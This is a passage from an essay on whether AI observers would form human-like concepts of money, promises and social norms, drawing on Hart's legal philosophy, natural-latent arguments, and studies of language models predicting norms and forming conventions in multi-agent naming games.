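He also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Both hear Mrs Gardner on the telephone with someone who is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour. She tells him to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people in it, one of them holding a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction but has to calculate every turn and near-collision on the way. The human's success with so little information looks like magic to the Martian.

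The theorem is trivially true for these Martians because they have no uncertainty. Dennett's answer is to consider what else could have happened, which gives the Martian a probability distribution again, over possible brokers and telephone calls. The possible ways of placing the order differ in almost every physical detail, but they have the same effect on the market because each is an order for 500 shares.

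A real AI can't measure every particle in a town, so it would have to predict from incomplete information, as the human in the contest does.

Dennett noticed a flaw in his own story. A Martian who bets with a human already treats that human as having beliefs and desires. He thought the Martians might fail to apply these concepts to us but couldn't lack them, since they must see themselves and one another this way. His argument doesn't carry over easily to money, because intelligent beings could presumably live without it, as Kocherlakota's villagers would if they remembered everything.

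### Do concepts depend on the observer's senses and aims?

Another objection, made in *Abstractions are not Natural*, is that observers share concepts only when they are already alike. For example, an observer with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue. A tarantula that sat through lectures on Bulgarian history still wouldn't have a good concept of Bulgaria. Honeybees have a concept for the dance that means nectar is about 40 metres away, and it took people years of study to learn it.

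The essay's clearest example is a game on a board of 36 squares, each black or white. One player scores by making the top half black and the bottom half white. Another scores by making the inner 16 squares black and the outer rim white. If both have limited memory, the first will probably learn the concept of a top half and the second the concept of a rim, although they have the same board and senses. Ruling out all such cases would require observers to have the same senses, surroundings, limitations and aims, and the claim would then be only that identical observers have identical concepts.

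Wentworth replied in the comments that observers do need to share an environment, but that the other differences between them matter less as they become more capable. People can't see infrared or radio waves, yet they learned about both and now use them. An observer with one narrow task may need only a few of the concepts available in its environment, but one that has to pursue many different goals will need most of them. Otherwise it would need impossibly large amounts of data or computing power, or it would get things wrong. He agreed that if general-purpose observers with different aims failed to converge on the same concepts, that would refute the hypothesis.

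Another commenter suggested putting both players on the same board. Each then has to predict the other, so each has reason to learn the other's concepts. An outside observer would have the same reason. If each player finishes its own board, the two boards will differ on 18 of the 36 squares, and an observer can tell from any one of those 18 which player finished the board. The player's aim is therefore redundant over those squares, even for an observer who doesn't care about halves or rims.

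This reply works particularly well for institutions, because the people who keep up a practice are part of the environment the observer is trying to predict. An AI that forecasts rents or traffic in Aston can hardly ignore what people there use as money. The objection still applies to an AI that only tracks asteroids, which has no reason to learn about money, and neither the reply nor the theorem implies that it will.

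The AI's senses also matter, because they determine what it can observe. An AI that read only Iraqi central bank announcements in 1993 would have wrongly concluded that the Swiss dinar was no longer money, however intelligent it was.

The same commenter added that distance is a natural abstraction but the metre isn't, since other cultures have used cubits and yards. Shells are related to money in general much as the metre is related to distance.

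### Is it harder to share concepts about action?

Yudkowsky predicted more specifically, in a comment on Wentworth's post, that an AI's concepts would match human ones noticeably well where they serve purely to predict the natural world. He said it wouldn't surprise him to find that an AI had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected the match to be worse for concepts about what one can do, and worse still for concepts that partly describe the thinker, such as "easy to understand". An AI may have nothing like effort, so it may lack this concept or have several where people have one.

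It isn't obvious where institutional concepts belong on this scale. One participant in the discussion listed "marriage" with "apple" and "gluon" as concepts that don't depend on the thinker's own make-up. Another disagreed, arguing that after a divorce and an annulment, a Catholic priest might say that two people had never been married, while their neighbours would say that they had. But this looks more like a difference between communities than between minds, because the priest and the neighbours follow different rules and an observer could learn both sets.

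Replying to Yudkowsky's comment about a year and a half later, Wentworth agreed that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" as people do when it thinks about its own affairs. But he suggested that "easy for a human to understand" might well be a natural concept for any mind that has to predict humans. By the same reasoning, a resident of Aston uses "you can buy bread with this" to decide what to do, while an AI that doesn't eat uses it to predict what bakers will do. Whether that prediction includes everything the resident means is a separate question, about the participant's point of view.

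### What do language models know about norms?

Language models are the closest thing to such observers that researchers can test. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. Each of 555 Americans had rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). GPT-4.5 then predicted the average rating of each scenario.

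The model's predictions accounted for 89% of the variation between scenarios. Overall, they were closer to the average ratings than any of the 555 participants' ratings were. When the researchers rounded the predictions to whole numbers, like the participants' ratings, the model still beat 553 participants. In a second study with later models, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0%.

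The comparison favours the models, because they were predicting an average while each participant was giving a personal rating. Someone who has no objection to belching in a lift, but knows that nearly everyone else objects, would count as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate how appropriate something is mostly report what they think the shared standard is. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), by the same four researchers, removed the difference by asking 320 people and six models to estimate the American norms for the same scenarios. The models were more accurate than most of the people.

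Some of the errors are odd. GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of 3.0 for waving to a friend in one's own room, but people had rated it 7.7. It predicted 2.7 for reading in church, but people had rated it 6.4, presumably because they were thinking of hymn books. Different models tended to get the same scenarios wrong, as Arbel and Hoffman's models did with the same contracts.

An average also leaves out how much people's answers vary. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) asked 26 models for the legally reasonable amount of 25 things, such as the hours of notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. It compared their answers with a survey of 500 people, about half of whom gave the reasonable amount and half the ideal one. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range, but the spread of answers differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions, usually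 because the models agreed with one another far more than people did. For example, nearly every model answered 24 hours for the landlord's notice.

| Median answer | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |
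| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the models lean towards the government, and perhaps towards companies. A simpler explanation for some of the answers may be that the models gave the official rule, while people gave their own sense of what is fair. For example, American immigration law gives the government 90 days to carry out a removal order, and California's tenancy law presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice. If so, the models had picked up one of two different latents. There is similarly an official and a popular rule about consent after a lie, and Arbel's models were also stricter than the public on that question.

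The models' answers also resembled those of white, male, older and more educated respondents more than those of other Americans. The differences were small but in the same direction for every family of models, so the models may have learned these groups' views slightly better than other people's.

### Ninety societies

All of these tests concern the United States, which has produced an enormous amount of text. A much harder test is whether a model can estimate how norms differ between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, September 2026) compared GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The survey covered 150 scenarios, each combining one of 15 behaviours with one of 10 situations.

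For each scenario, the researchers measured how well a model's estimates tracked the differences between societies. The average correlation ranged from 0.23 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. We can convert such figures into bits if we assume that the ratings follow bell curves, in which case a correlation of $r$ corresponds to

$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 - r^2).$$

The models' estimates then carry only 0.04 to 0.08 bits of information about where a society stands on a typical scenario. Error in the survey explains little of this, since someone who knew the true averages perfectly would have reached a correlation of about 0.90 with the survey's figures, which corresponds to 1.2 bits.

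The models' estimates also varied less than half as much between societies as the survey's averages did, which made the societies look too similar. A smaller spread can be reasonable, because a forecaster who knows little about a society should guess close to the world average. At GPT-5's correlation of 0.27, the best guesses would vary only about 27% as much as the survey's averages. GPT-5's estimates varied 49% as much, which may have been too much for a correlation that low.

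Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The models did best on behaviour that respondents were likely to call vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that this is because people write more explicitly about differences over such behaviour. That seems plausible, since guidebooks warn tourists about kissing in public but seldom mention reading a newspaper.

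The errors were smaller for more developed societies, possibly because there was more text to learn from. Most of this pattern disappeared once the researchers controlled for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied across scenarios. Because these features are correlated with development, we can't tell from the study how much the amount of text matters.

Asking the models in the local language helped only a little. Algeria and Saudi Arabia offer the cleanest comparison, because people in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models recovered the difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to the ones they gave for the United States. For the fourth, the United States was the second-closest match.

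Most of the survey's respondents were students, and the samples weren't representative of their countries. But the students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples, and telling GPT-5 that the respondents were students hardly improved its estimates.

These results fit the account of concepts that are redundant only within a community. A model can learn what most societies have in common from almost any large collection of text, but to learn what is specific to Algeria, it needs Algerian text and has to recognise it as Algerian. The models had the concept of a local norm, since they gave different answers for different countries, but in many scenarios they could not reliably identify the norm. Stronger models released since then may well do better.

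### How far outside is a language model?

A model that learns from a community's own texts isn't wholly outside that community. An AI watching Aston through a camera would see shells change hands and would have to work out why. A language model learns from what the residents wrote, in which they use the word "money", complain about prices and explain to their children how money works. Its training data already contains their concepts and the words they use for them.

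The success of language models on American norms therefore shows that people's writing contains enough to recover those norms. It is much weaker evidence that an observer would form the same concepts from conduct alone, which is what the argument about aliens and laws requires. The models' failures are also hard to interpret. A model that doesn't know how Algerians feel about talking on a bus may have had no evidence, because hardly anybody has written about it. An AI that had watched passengers on Algerian buses for a week might have learned this easily.

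A better test would train a model only on records of conduct, such as who handed what to whom, with no human writing. Researchers could look for a variable inside the model that tracks the local money. They could also give it records from a town with a different currency and see whether it adapts faster than a model trained without any records of trade.

The traveller with the printed slips was only partly an outsider, because she came from somewhere that had its own money. Once the baker, the driver and the dentist had all taken the slips, she could apply a concept she already had. An AI that had never come across money would also have to form the concept.

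## What does a predictive model of a practice leave out?

Suppose an AI watching Aston can predict which shells every baker will take. It has found the variable that explains the town's trade, but it may lack the bakers' concept of money. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised much the same doubt about outside observers of a legal system in *The Concept of Law* (1961).

In the chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, Hart describes an observer who has watched a traffic signal in a busy street for some time and can predict that traffic will probably stop when the light turns red. He treats the light as a natural sign, as clouds are a sign of rain. But for the drivers, a red light is a reason to stop and grounds for criticising anyone who doesn't.

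Hart called the drivers' attitude the internal point of view and the observer's the external one. Shapiro points out in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006) that these names are a little misleading. Taking the internal point of view means accepting a rule as a standard for oneself and others. Someone who obeys the law only to avoid punishment doesn't do this, even though he lives inside the system as much as a judge does. People can accept a rule for any reason, and without thinking it morally right. For example, a judge may apply the law only to collect a salary.

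### Being obliged and having an obligation

If a gunman orders Ben to hand over his money, Ben is obliged to do it but has no obligation to. Saying he is obliged is mainly a claim about what he fears, while saying he has an obligation would mean that some rule applied to him.

The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin tried to reduce obligations to predictions. On his account, a man has an obligation to do something if he is likely to suffer for not doing it. Hart objected that a man who has bribed the police may have no chance of being punished for avoiding military service, yet we can say without contradiction that he has an obligation to report for it. Hart's more basic objection was that people who accept a rule treat a breach as a *reason* for punishment, not only as a sign that punishment is coming. He didn't think obligation was a feeling either. A swindler who disappears without paying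 the rent has an obligation to pay, even if he never felt any pressure to.

### Three statements about one promise

Ben has promised to drive Ana to the airport on Friday. Consider three statements about this:

1. "People here treat Ben as owing Ana a lift."
2. "By their rules, Ben owes Ana a lift."
3. "I owe Ana a lift" (spoken by Ben).

An anthropologist could make the first statement. It reports what people do and think, and she needn't have any view about whether promises bind.

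The second is what the legal philosopher Joseph Raz called a detached statement. Carpentier, in *Legal Statements* (2023), gives the example of a meat-eater who warns a vegetarian friend not to eat a dish because it has meat in it. The meat-eater doesn't accept the rule against eating meat, but gives advice from the point of view of someone who does. A lawyer can advise a client in the same way about a law the lawyer thinks is foolish. Hart eventually accepted Raz's category, somewhat reluctantly.

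The first two statements usually agree, but they can come apart.

| | Everybody knows of the promise | Only Ben remembers it | Ana has let Ben off, but only the two of them know |
|---|---|---|---|
| People here treat Ben as owing Ana a lift | True | False | True |
| By their rules, Ben owes Ana a lift | True | True | False |

A natural latent over behaviour can represent the first statement if it covers the right people. We can learn how the town treats promisors from any large batch of promises, but we may need evidence from Ana or Ben to learn that this promise exists.

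For the second statement, the observer needs a rule that she can apply to cases nobody else knows about, not just a tally of who reproaches whom. One such rule is "a promise binds until the speaker keeps it or the listener releases him". She can learn this rule from behaviour too. Ana releases Ben on Wednesday, but the neighbours go on blaming him for staying at home until they hear about it on Saturday. They then agree that he has owed her nothing since Wednesday. To explain this, the observer needs one variable for what Ben owed and another for what people thought he owed.

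The two variables will be hard to tell apart in ordinary data. If they differ in one case in twenty, knowing one leaves at most 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the other. A model with limited memory might keep only one of them, and it could easily be the wrong one for someone who wants to know what Ben owes.

Philosophers still disagree about what detached statements mean. Hart offered the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who had a similar puzzle, the example of an interpreter in a German prison camp. When an officer orders English-speaking prisoners to stand, the interpreter shouts "Stand up!", using the language of command without giving the order. Carpentier reports Eugenio Bulygin's objection that a translation doesn't describe anything. McBride (2017), in *Detached Statements*, analyses such statements as conditionals in which the "ought" governs the whole sentence, roughly "it ought to be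 that, if you are a vegetarian, you don't eat this". Raz denied that they were conditionals. An observer probably doesn't need to settle this, because on either view she can use the town's rule and what passed between Ana and Ben to work out whether the second statement is correct.

If Ben accepts the town's rules, the third statement is correct exactly when the second one is, and conditional entropy cannot distinguish variables that always take the same value. But by making the third statement, Ben accepts that the rule applies to him, and if he is sincere he will normally set his alarm for Friday.

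Part of this difference comes from knowing which person in a situation is you, rather than from rules. The philosopher John Perry described in 1979 how he once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had already known that somebody was making a mess. Similarly, Ben could know that someone had promised Ana a lift and have forgotten that he was the one who promised.

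### The case that nothing is missing

Hart's observer recorded only that cars stopped at red lights. A better observer would also record that drivers hoot at anyone who goes through one, that the offender waves an apology, and that some people stop at an empty junction at three in the morning. Drivers treat going through a red light as wrong, and not merely as unexpected, as they would a cloud that brought no rain.

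Criticism, excuses and self-reproach are all behaviour, so a full predictive model has to include them. Shapiro interprets accepting a rule as a commitment to conform to it, to criticise people who don't, to refrain from criticising those critics, and to use words such as "ought" and "wrong" in doing so. Each of these has visible effects. They also distinguish rules from habits, since hardly anyone regrets saying "um" less often than usual.

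The mediation condition gives the same result. Suppose drivers stop at red out of habit in some towns and because of a rule in others. Across the towns, hooting by one driver will correlate with apologies by another, because both happen mainly where there is a rule. A latent that recorded only whether cars stop would not explain this correlation. To be natural over everything drivers do, it would have to include whether they treat stopping as a standard.

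Hart would have accepted much of this. He was an outside observer himself. He described how officials accept rules without having to accept them himself, and he objected to observers who leave that acceptance out. *The Internal Point of View as a Rational Choice?* argues that his analysis doesn't rule out explaining social rules by rational choice. If so, a predictive theory might explain why people take the internal point of view.

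The model would predict that Ben will ring Ana if his car breaks down and offer to pay for her taxi, and that she will forgive him for a flat tyre but not for a hangover. It is hard to name a fact about the promise that such a model lacks.

### The reply

The strongest reply is that somebody could know all these facts and not be bound by any of them. Suppose Ben has a copy of the model, and it gives a 96% chance that he will drive Ana to the airport. That doesn't help him decide whether to get up at six o'clock on Friday morning. If he treats his promise only as evidence of what he will do, he can stay in bed and revise the forecast. To keep the promise as a promise, he has to treat it as a reason to get up.

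More facts of the same kind wouldn't help. Shapiro quotes Jules Coleman and Brian Leiter's point that a rule cannot have authority merely because people treat it as giving them reasons. Ben can believe that everyone in town treats promises as binding and still wonder why he should treat them that way.

The reply needs one qualification, because being "bound" by a rule can mean either owing something under it or accepting it. The swindler is bound in the first sense. He owes rent under the town's rules, and a good model of the town would list him among its debtors. It would also list an anthropologist who rented a room there, however detached her interest in the place. But having the model wouldn't make either of them accept the rule. An attitude is still missing, and nobody acquires one just by adding another fact to a model.

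Whether the model also omits a fact depends on what Ben means by "I owe Ana a lift". On Shapiro's reading, Hart thought that such statements express the speaker's acceptance of a rule, much as an umpire's "Out!" expresses a judgement without describing one. If that is right, there is no extra fact to omit. Raz thought that a committed statement like this makes a moral claim, here that Ben really ought to drive Ana. If there are moral facts, the model may be missing one, and the observer couldn't recover it from conduct, for the same reason she couldn't recover Scanlon's duty from watching Tongans.

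So recovering the variable can give an observer what she needs to make the first two statements, but it doesn't enable her to make the third sincerely.

### Can a whole community be wrong?

An observer can be wrong about Aston's money, but it is less clear that Aston itself can be. Thomasson argues that a community can't make one kind of mistake about its money. On her account, a thing is money in a community if and only if it meets some set of conditions that the community accepts as sufficient for being money. People who accept that cowry shells count as money therefore can't discover that cowries were never money. People who classed whales as fish could be wrong, because accepting a rule about fish doesn't make it true.

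This protection against error covers only conditions that people accept as sufficient, not ones they think necessary, so a community could wrongly believe that all money must be backed by gold. It also applies only to the community as a whole, so a single member can be mistaken.

In Thomasson's view, outsiders have to discover what another society's money is, and they have no more protection from error than they do in chemistry. But they can refer to it before they understand it. A foreigner could point at a pile of dollar bills and invent a word for whatever institutional features the bills have. An unlabelled variable in an AI's model of Aston might refer to money in a similar way.

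In *Infallibilism and Human Kinds* (2010), Guala rejects even the narrow protection. He argues that it doesn't follow from the theory of collective acceptance its defenders rely on, and that it gives a poor account of money in particular. Two examples from Guala and colleagues suggest why. One-cent euro coins are officially recognized, but people rarely pay with them. Prisoners have used stamps and packets of ramen as a medium of exchange, and this would have worked whether or not the prisoners thought of these items as money.

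Suppose a town accepts that one-cent coins are money, but no shop takes them. On Guala's view the town is wrong about its own money, but on Thomasson's it is right, and the coins are money that nobody uses. An observer can track the coins' status and their use with separate variables, so she doesn't have to choose between the two views.

Some social facts don't depend on acceptance at all. Khalidi's examples are recession and racism, which can exist even if nobody has beliefs about them. A model fitted to a town's hiring records might therefore reveal racism that every resident would sincerely deny.

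Law is harder to classify. Hart compared courts with the official scorer of a game. The scorer's ruling is final but can still be wrong, because the game isn't "scorer's discretion", Hart's name for a game in which the score is whatever the scorer says. A supreme court can likewise misread a statute, even though no higher court can correct it. But if every court repeats the misreading for fifty years, and people buy houses and write wills in reliance on it, at some point it becomes the law. This may not happen on any particular day, and a model fitted to the courts' decisions would show nothing unusual at any point.

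Officials also classify things for reasons that have little to do with accurate description. In 1893 the United States Supreme Court held that tomatoes were vegetables under an import tariff, although botanists call them fruit. Smit and Buekens (2023) argue that institutions revise their official judgements in response to regulatory pressure, which tends to produce categories that lump unlike things together. They conclude that such categories are ill-suited to scientific theories. That seems fair for botany, but an observer predicting what an importer will owe needs the official category.

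### Dissenters who are right

A latent fitted to what most people do tends to treat a dissenter as noise. If eight of nine Aston records show shells and one shows beads, the odds against beads being the town's money are $9^7$ to 1, or about 4.8 million to 1. Treating the bead record as noise is reasonable for a convention like Aston's, where the majority's practice makes the rule.

What most people do and believe doesn't settle what every rule is. Suppose everybody in Aston parks beside the church on Sundays, and all but one resident believe it is legal. That resident has read the by-law and knows it isn't. Similarly, Shapiro notes that jaywalking may be illegal in a place where everybody does it. Hart explained such cases by distinguishing primary rules, which tell people what to do, from secondary rules, which are about the primary rules. A rule of recognition is a secondary rule that officials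 use to identify the law, for example by checking whether the council passed it. The resident is right because the by-law passes a test that the town's officials accept.

A latent fitted only to observations of parked cars cannot represent the claim of a person who would win a parking dispute in court. A latent that also covers how courts settle disputes can represent it by predicting that she would win. But if nobody ever goes to court over parking, there may be very little evidence from which to learn this.

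The Meriam people's claim to Mer Island is a real example with much higher stakes. In 1971, a judge called the Yolŋu people's system of law "subtle and elaborate" but still rejected their land claim. A model fitted to official conduct before the High Court upheld the Meriam claim in 1992 would have classified the islanders as mistaken about Australian law. Someone could reply that the court changed the law that year and the islanders had been wrong until then. Epstein notes that anyone who criticises lawyers and legislators for misappropriating property is at least somewhat committed to the idea that the law can get property wrong.

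Sometimes a rule doesn't yet settle who is right. Suppose the airline moves Ana's flight from noon to four in the morning. Ana thinks Ben's promise still covers it, Ben thinks it doesn't, and the town has never faced such a case. Hart argues in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* that when no firm convention settles how a general term applies, whoever resolves the doubt must make something like a choice. A model could still give an 80% chance that the neighbours will side with Ana, but that would be a forecast of their choice rather than a discovery about what the rule already required.

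A predictive model of a practice has the most difficulty accommodating a dissenter who appeals to no rule that her community accepts. *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law* recounts that Hart's critics pointed out that duties can go beyond practices, giving the example of what we owe to future generations. If a town is burning down its forest and one woman insists that the trees are owed to people not yet born, she may well be right about what the town ought to do, but a model of the town's conduct can record only that she made the claim, not whether it is true.

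Secondary rules also let people change rules and obligations. A council can ban parking by the church from midnight, before any driver has behaved differently, and Ana can release Ben from his promise with one sentence. Hart observed that people in a society with only primary rules could do neither. An observer who has learned only the regularities in people's conduct has to wait for new data after each such change, while one who has also learned the rules for making changes can learn of the parking ban from the council's vote.

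### After the people have gone

If everyone left Aston and the AI kept its model of the town, the variable for the local money would still have the value "shells", but nobody would be there to accept them.

The simplest answer is that the variable now refers to a historical fact. Thomasson notes that cowry shells stop being money when people stop accepting them, but it remains true that they once were money, and everyone who uses money today could be mistaken about that. So the community's protection from error ends when the community does. The latent may still be natural over the surviving records, but it no longer predicts what any baker will do. In a further experiment by Guala and colleagues, participants named both social properties of money, such as being a medium of exchange, and physical ones, such as having a serial number. They rated the social properties as more important, but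 only the physical ones outlast the community.

The variable might instead refer to what Aston's residents *would* have accepted, which is much less secure. Suppose that every shell they ever used was large and came from the north beach. One AI's variable tracks large shells, another's tracks shells from the north beach, and both AIs predicted every sale correctly. The theorem in *Natural Latents* doesn't distinguish the two variables, because conditional entropy weights each case by its probability under the model, so a case with zero probability adds nothing. Years later, somebody finds a small shell on the north beach. The AIs disagree about whether it would have bought a loaf, and no baker is left to ask. If the residents would have had to decide the question when it first came up, there may never have been an answer.

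Promises raise a further problem because they are meant to bind people later. Suppose Ben promises Ana on Tuesday that he will give her a lift on Friday, and the whole town gives up the practice of promising on Thursday night. Does Ben still owe Ana the lift? According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle holds that institutional facts depend on the community's attitudes at the time, together with a residue of past events. On that view, Ben's obligation probably lapses with the practice. Other philosophers give history a larger role. A mark is a footprint only if a foot made it, and somebody is president only if there has been an election. Similarly, Ben's promise might still bind him on Friday because the practice was in force when he made it. Scanlon would presumably say that Ben still owes the lift with or without the practice, since he led Ana to count on him and she hasn't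 released him.

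## What happens to a convention when AI systems take part in it?

An AI that only watches Aston through a camera has no effect on what the bakers accept. If it also buys bread, advises traders or writes up their accounts, its beliefs about the town's money help determine what counts as money there.

Zack M. Davis explains the difference with three examples in *How do socially-constructed concepts work?!*. An alien AI observing Earth without touching it would benefit from a concept of trees, because it could infer roots from a trunk and leaves. It would also benefit from a concept of Christmas, which predicts what many people do at the same time each year. But trees would exist even if humans had no concept of them, whereas Christmas would not. Adulthood is a mixed case. People do mature, but societies draw the line at different ages, and the line determines who may sign a contract. To predict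 whether a 17-year-old can sign one, the alien should ask whether her society considers her an adult, since a court may have emancipated her early.

An observer who only predicts can treat Christmas just like trees, but someone who acts can't, because in Davis's phrase a "map" is exerting control over the "territory". People consult the shared concept of Christmas when they decide what to do, so anyone who can change the concept can change the behaviour it describes. Davis finds it alarming that this gives agents a reason to fight over shared maps.

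### A forecast that traders read

Suppose Aston's traders are deciding whether to take a new banknote. One in ten will always take it and one in ten never will. The rest will take it if they expect enough other traders to, and "enough" varies evenly among them from 40% to 80%. If everybody expects a share $q$ of traders to accept the note, the share who actually do is

$$A(q) = \begin{cases} 0.1 & q < 0.4 \\ 0.1 + 2(q - 0.4) & 0.4 \le q \le 0.8 \\ 0.9 & q > 0.8. \end{cases}$$

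Now suppose an AI publishes a forecast $q$ and everyone believes it. The forecast comes true if $A(q) = q$, which happens at 10%, 70% and 90%. An AI that cared only about accuracy could publish any of these numbers and be right, though a trader holding many of the notes would have a strong preference among them. More data about the town wouldn't help the AI choose, because the outcome depends on which number it publishes.

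The 70% forecast is unstable. If the AI forecasts 72%, 74% of traders accept the note. If everyone then expects each week's acceptance to match the previous week's, it rises to 78%, 86% and finally 90%. With an initial forecast of 68%, acceptance is 66% in the first week, then falls to 62%, 54%, 38% and 10%.

Traders would probably also remember what happened last week. Suppose 90% of them accepted the note then, and the AI wrongly forecasts 10% for this week. If traders give the forecast a weight of $w$ and last week's experience the rest, they expect a fraction $0.9 - 0.8w$ to accept the note. When $w$ is more than a quarter, that fraction is below 70%, and acceptance slides to 10% even if the AI never publishes anything again. The forecast would have been false if the AI had not published it.

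Forecasts about money tend to be self-fulfilling because people benefit from treating money as others do, but forecasts about traffic can be self-defeating. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 copies of a GPT model chose between two identical roads every day. An even split would have given everyone a 60-minute journey. When a daily tip named the road that had been emptier the day before, the average journey was 64 minutes. The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers would see the tip and switch, so the emptier road might become congested. About 96% of the agents chose the road the tip hadn't named, and the average rose to 95 minutes. An agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, but few did, and the pattern persisted after 100 rounds.

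Groups of 20 people given the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split, presumably because they disagreed about how to interpret the warning. Nearly all the agents, by contrast, responded to it the same way. Two other families of models shifted in the same direction but didn't converge on one road.

### Can language models form a convention?

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had groups of 24 language-model agents play a naming game. It is simpler than Ana and Ben's fruit game because the agents have no objects to look at. The program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if their letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's memory holds its last five interactions, and the agents aren't told that they belong to a group.

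The prompt asks the model to predict a player's next move, as an outside observer would. The program then plays that prediction as the move, so the model's forecast of the convention also contributes to it.

The groups settled on a single letter with all four models tested, taking about 15 rounds with three of them. They chose some letters more often than others, even though some of the models showed no preference when tested alone. In a version with only two letters, a Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory picked M 50.8% of the time, which is not statistically different from chance. By the third interaction, the figure had risen to 56.3%.

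The bias came from how the agents responded to their memories. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Most histories are harmless on their own, but a slight lean towards M makes agents meet M more often, and so succeed with it more often. Someone who tested one agent at a time before releasing a thousand of them would have missed this effect.

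### Are the models remembering the experiment?

Language models are trained on text about coordination games, so Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argued in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the agents might be reproducing known results. They showed the rules to 14 models and asked whether the set-up was familiar. Most of the models correctly identified a coordination game and the best move after a success, which is to repeat it, but fewer could predict that the whole group would converge. They also objected that the simulation's code narrowed an agent's list of names to the one that had just matched, which made it trivial that the agent would use that name again.

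The experimenters, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that this rule is a standard part of the game and works only locally. Different pairs will match on different names, so the rule alone does not explain how the whole group ends up with one. The experimenters also asked models whether they were facing one partner or a population, and the models always answered one partner. An agent that followed the textbook advice for one partner would stick with the first name that worked, and the group would never agree. A memorised script would not explain why a determined minority can overturn a settled convention, or why some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned one without outside pressure.

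The reply is convincing about which name wins, because the agents could not have learned from a textbook that it should be M. It is less convincing about speed, because agents that recognize the type of game could well agree faster than agents that don't. Barrie and Törnberg point out that a similar problem arises with people. Economics students are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in coordination games, and the sociologist Anthony Giddens observed that the concepts of social science enter the practices they describe. This resembles the case of Davis's map, with academics supplying the description.

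### Agreement at first sight

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) ran the naming game on 12 fairly small models, again with 24 agents and ten names. Ten of the models usually formed conventions. Six did so within 50 interactions, the earliest the test could detect one. In the classical naming game, whose agents follow a few fixed rules, the median time to form a convention is 2,076 interactions.

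Complete records survived for five of the six. In those five, the agents matched in every one of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list. They all began with the same answer, so they had nothing to negotiate.

But every agent had seen the names in the same order, and the program used the first name whenever it couldn't read a reply, so Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent. The same five models now needed between 75 and 129 interactions, which is still at least 16 times faster than the classical game. The agents within each group still agreed on one name, so they shared a preference for the name as well as for its place in the list. A model's ability to identify the game when asked didn't predict its behavior, which is some evidence against the idea that recognition explains everything.

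Language models don't always agree quickly. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studies a different version of the naming game, in which a model answers only yes or no to a proposed word. When the models' answers were almost free of randomness, groups of 150 agents running one of the three models had not settled on a word after 175,000 steps.

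### Large groups and sparse networks

The mean-field town settled on shells or beads by chance. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that chance matters less as a group of identical models grows. They recorded how four models respond to every possible memory when choosing between two words, and used the results to simulate populations of different sizes. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

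A group doesn't always settle on the word a single agent prefers. A single Llama agent choosing between "straight" and "gay" leaned towards "straight", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". Groups of different models can also settle on different words. Single Qwen, Phi, GPT and Llama agents had nearly the same preferences between "her" and "his", but groups of 24 Qwen or Phi agents converged on "her", while GPT and Llama groups converged on "his".

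If large populations of one model ran the shops in both Aston and Barford, both towns would end up with whichever money that model's populations favour, so their choices would no longer be independent. Barford's records would then reveal Aston's choice, even if no trader had ever crossed the river, and the convention would be redundant across every town that used the model. An observer who mapped communities by looking for matching customs would mistake the two towns for one community. Nobody has tested this with money, but the simulations imply it if choosing a money works like choosing a word.

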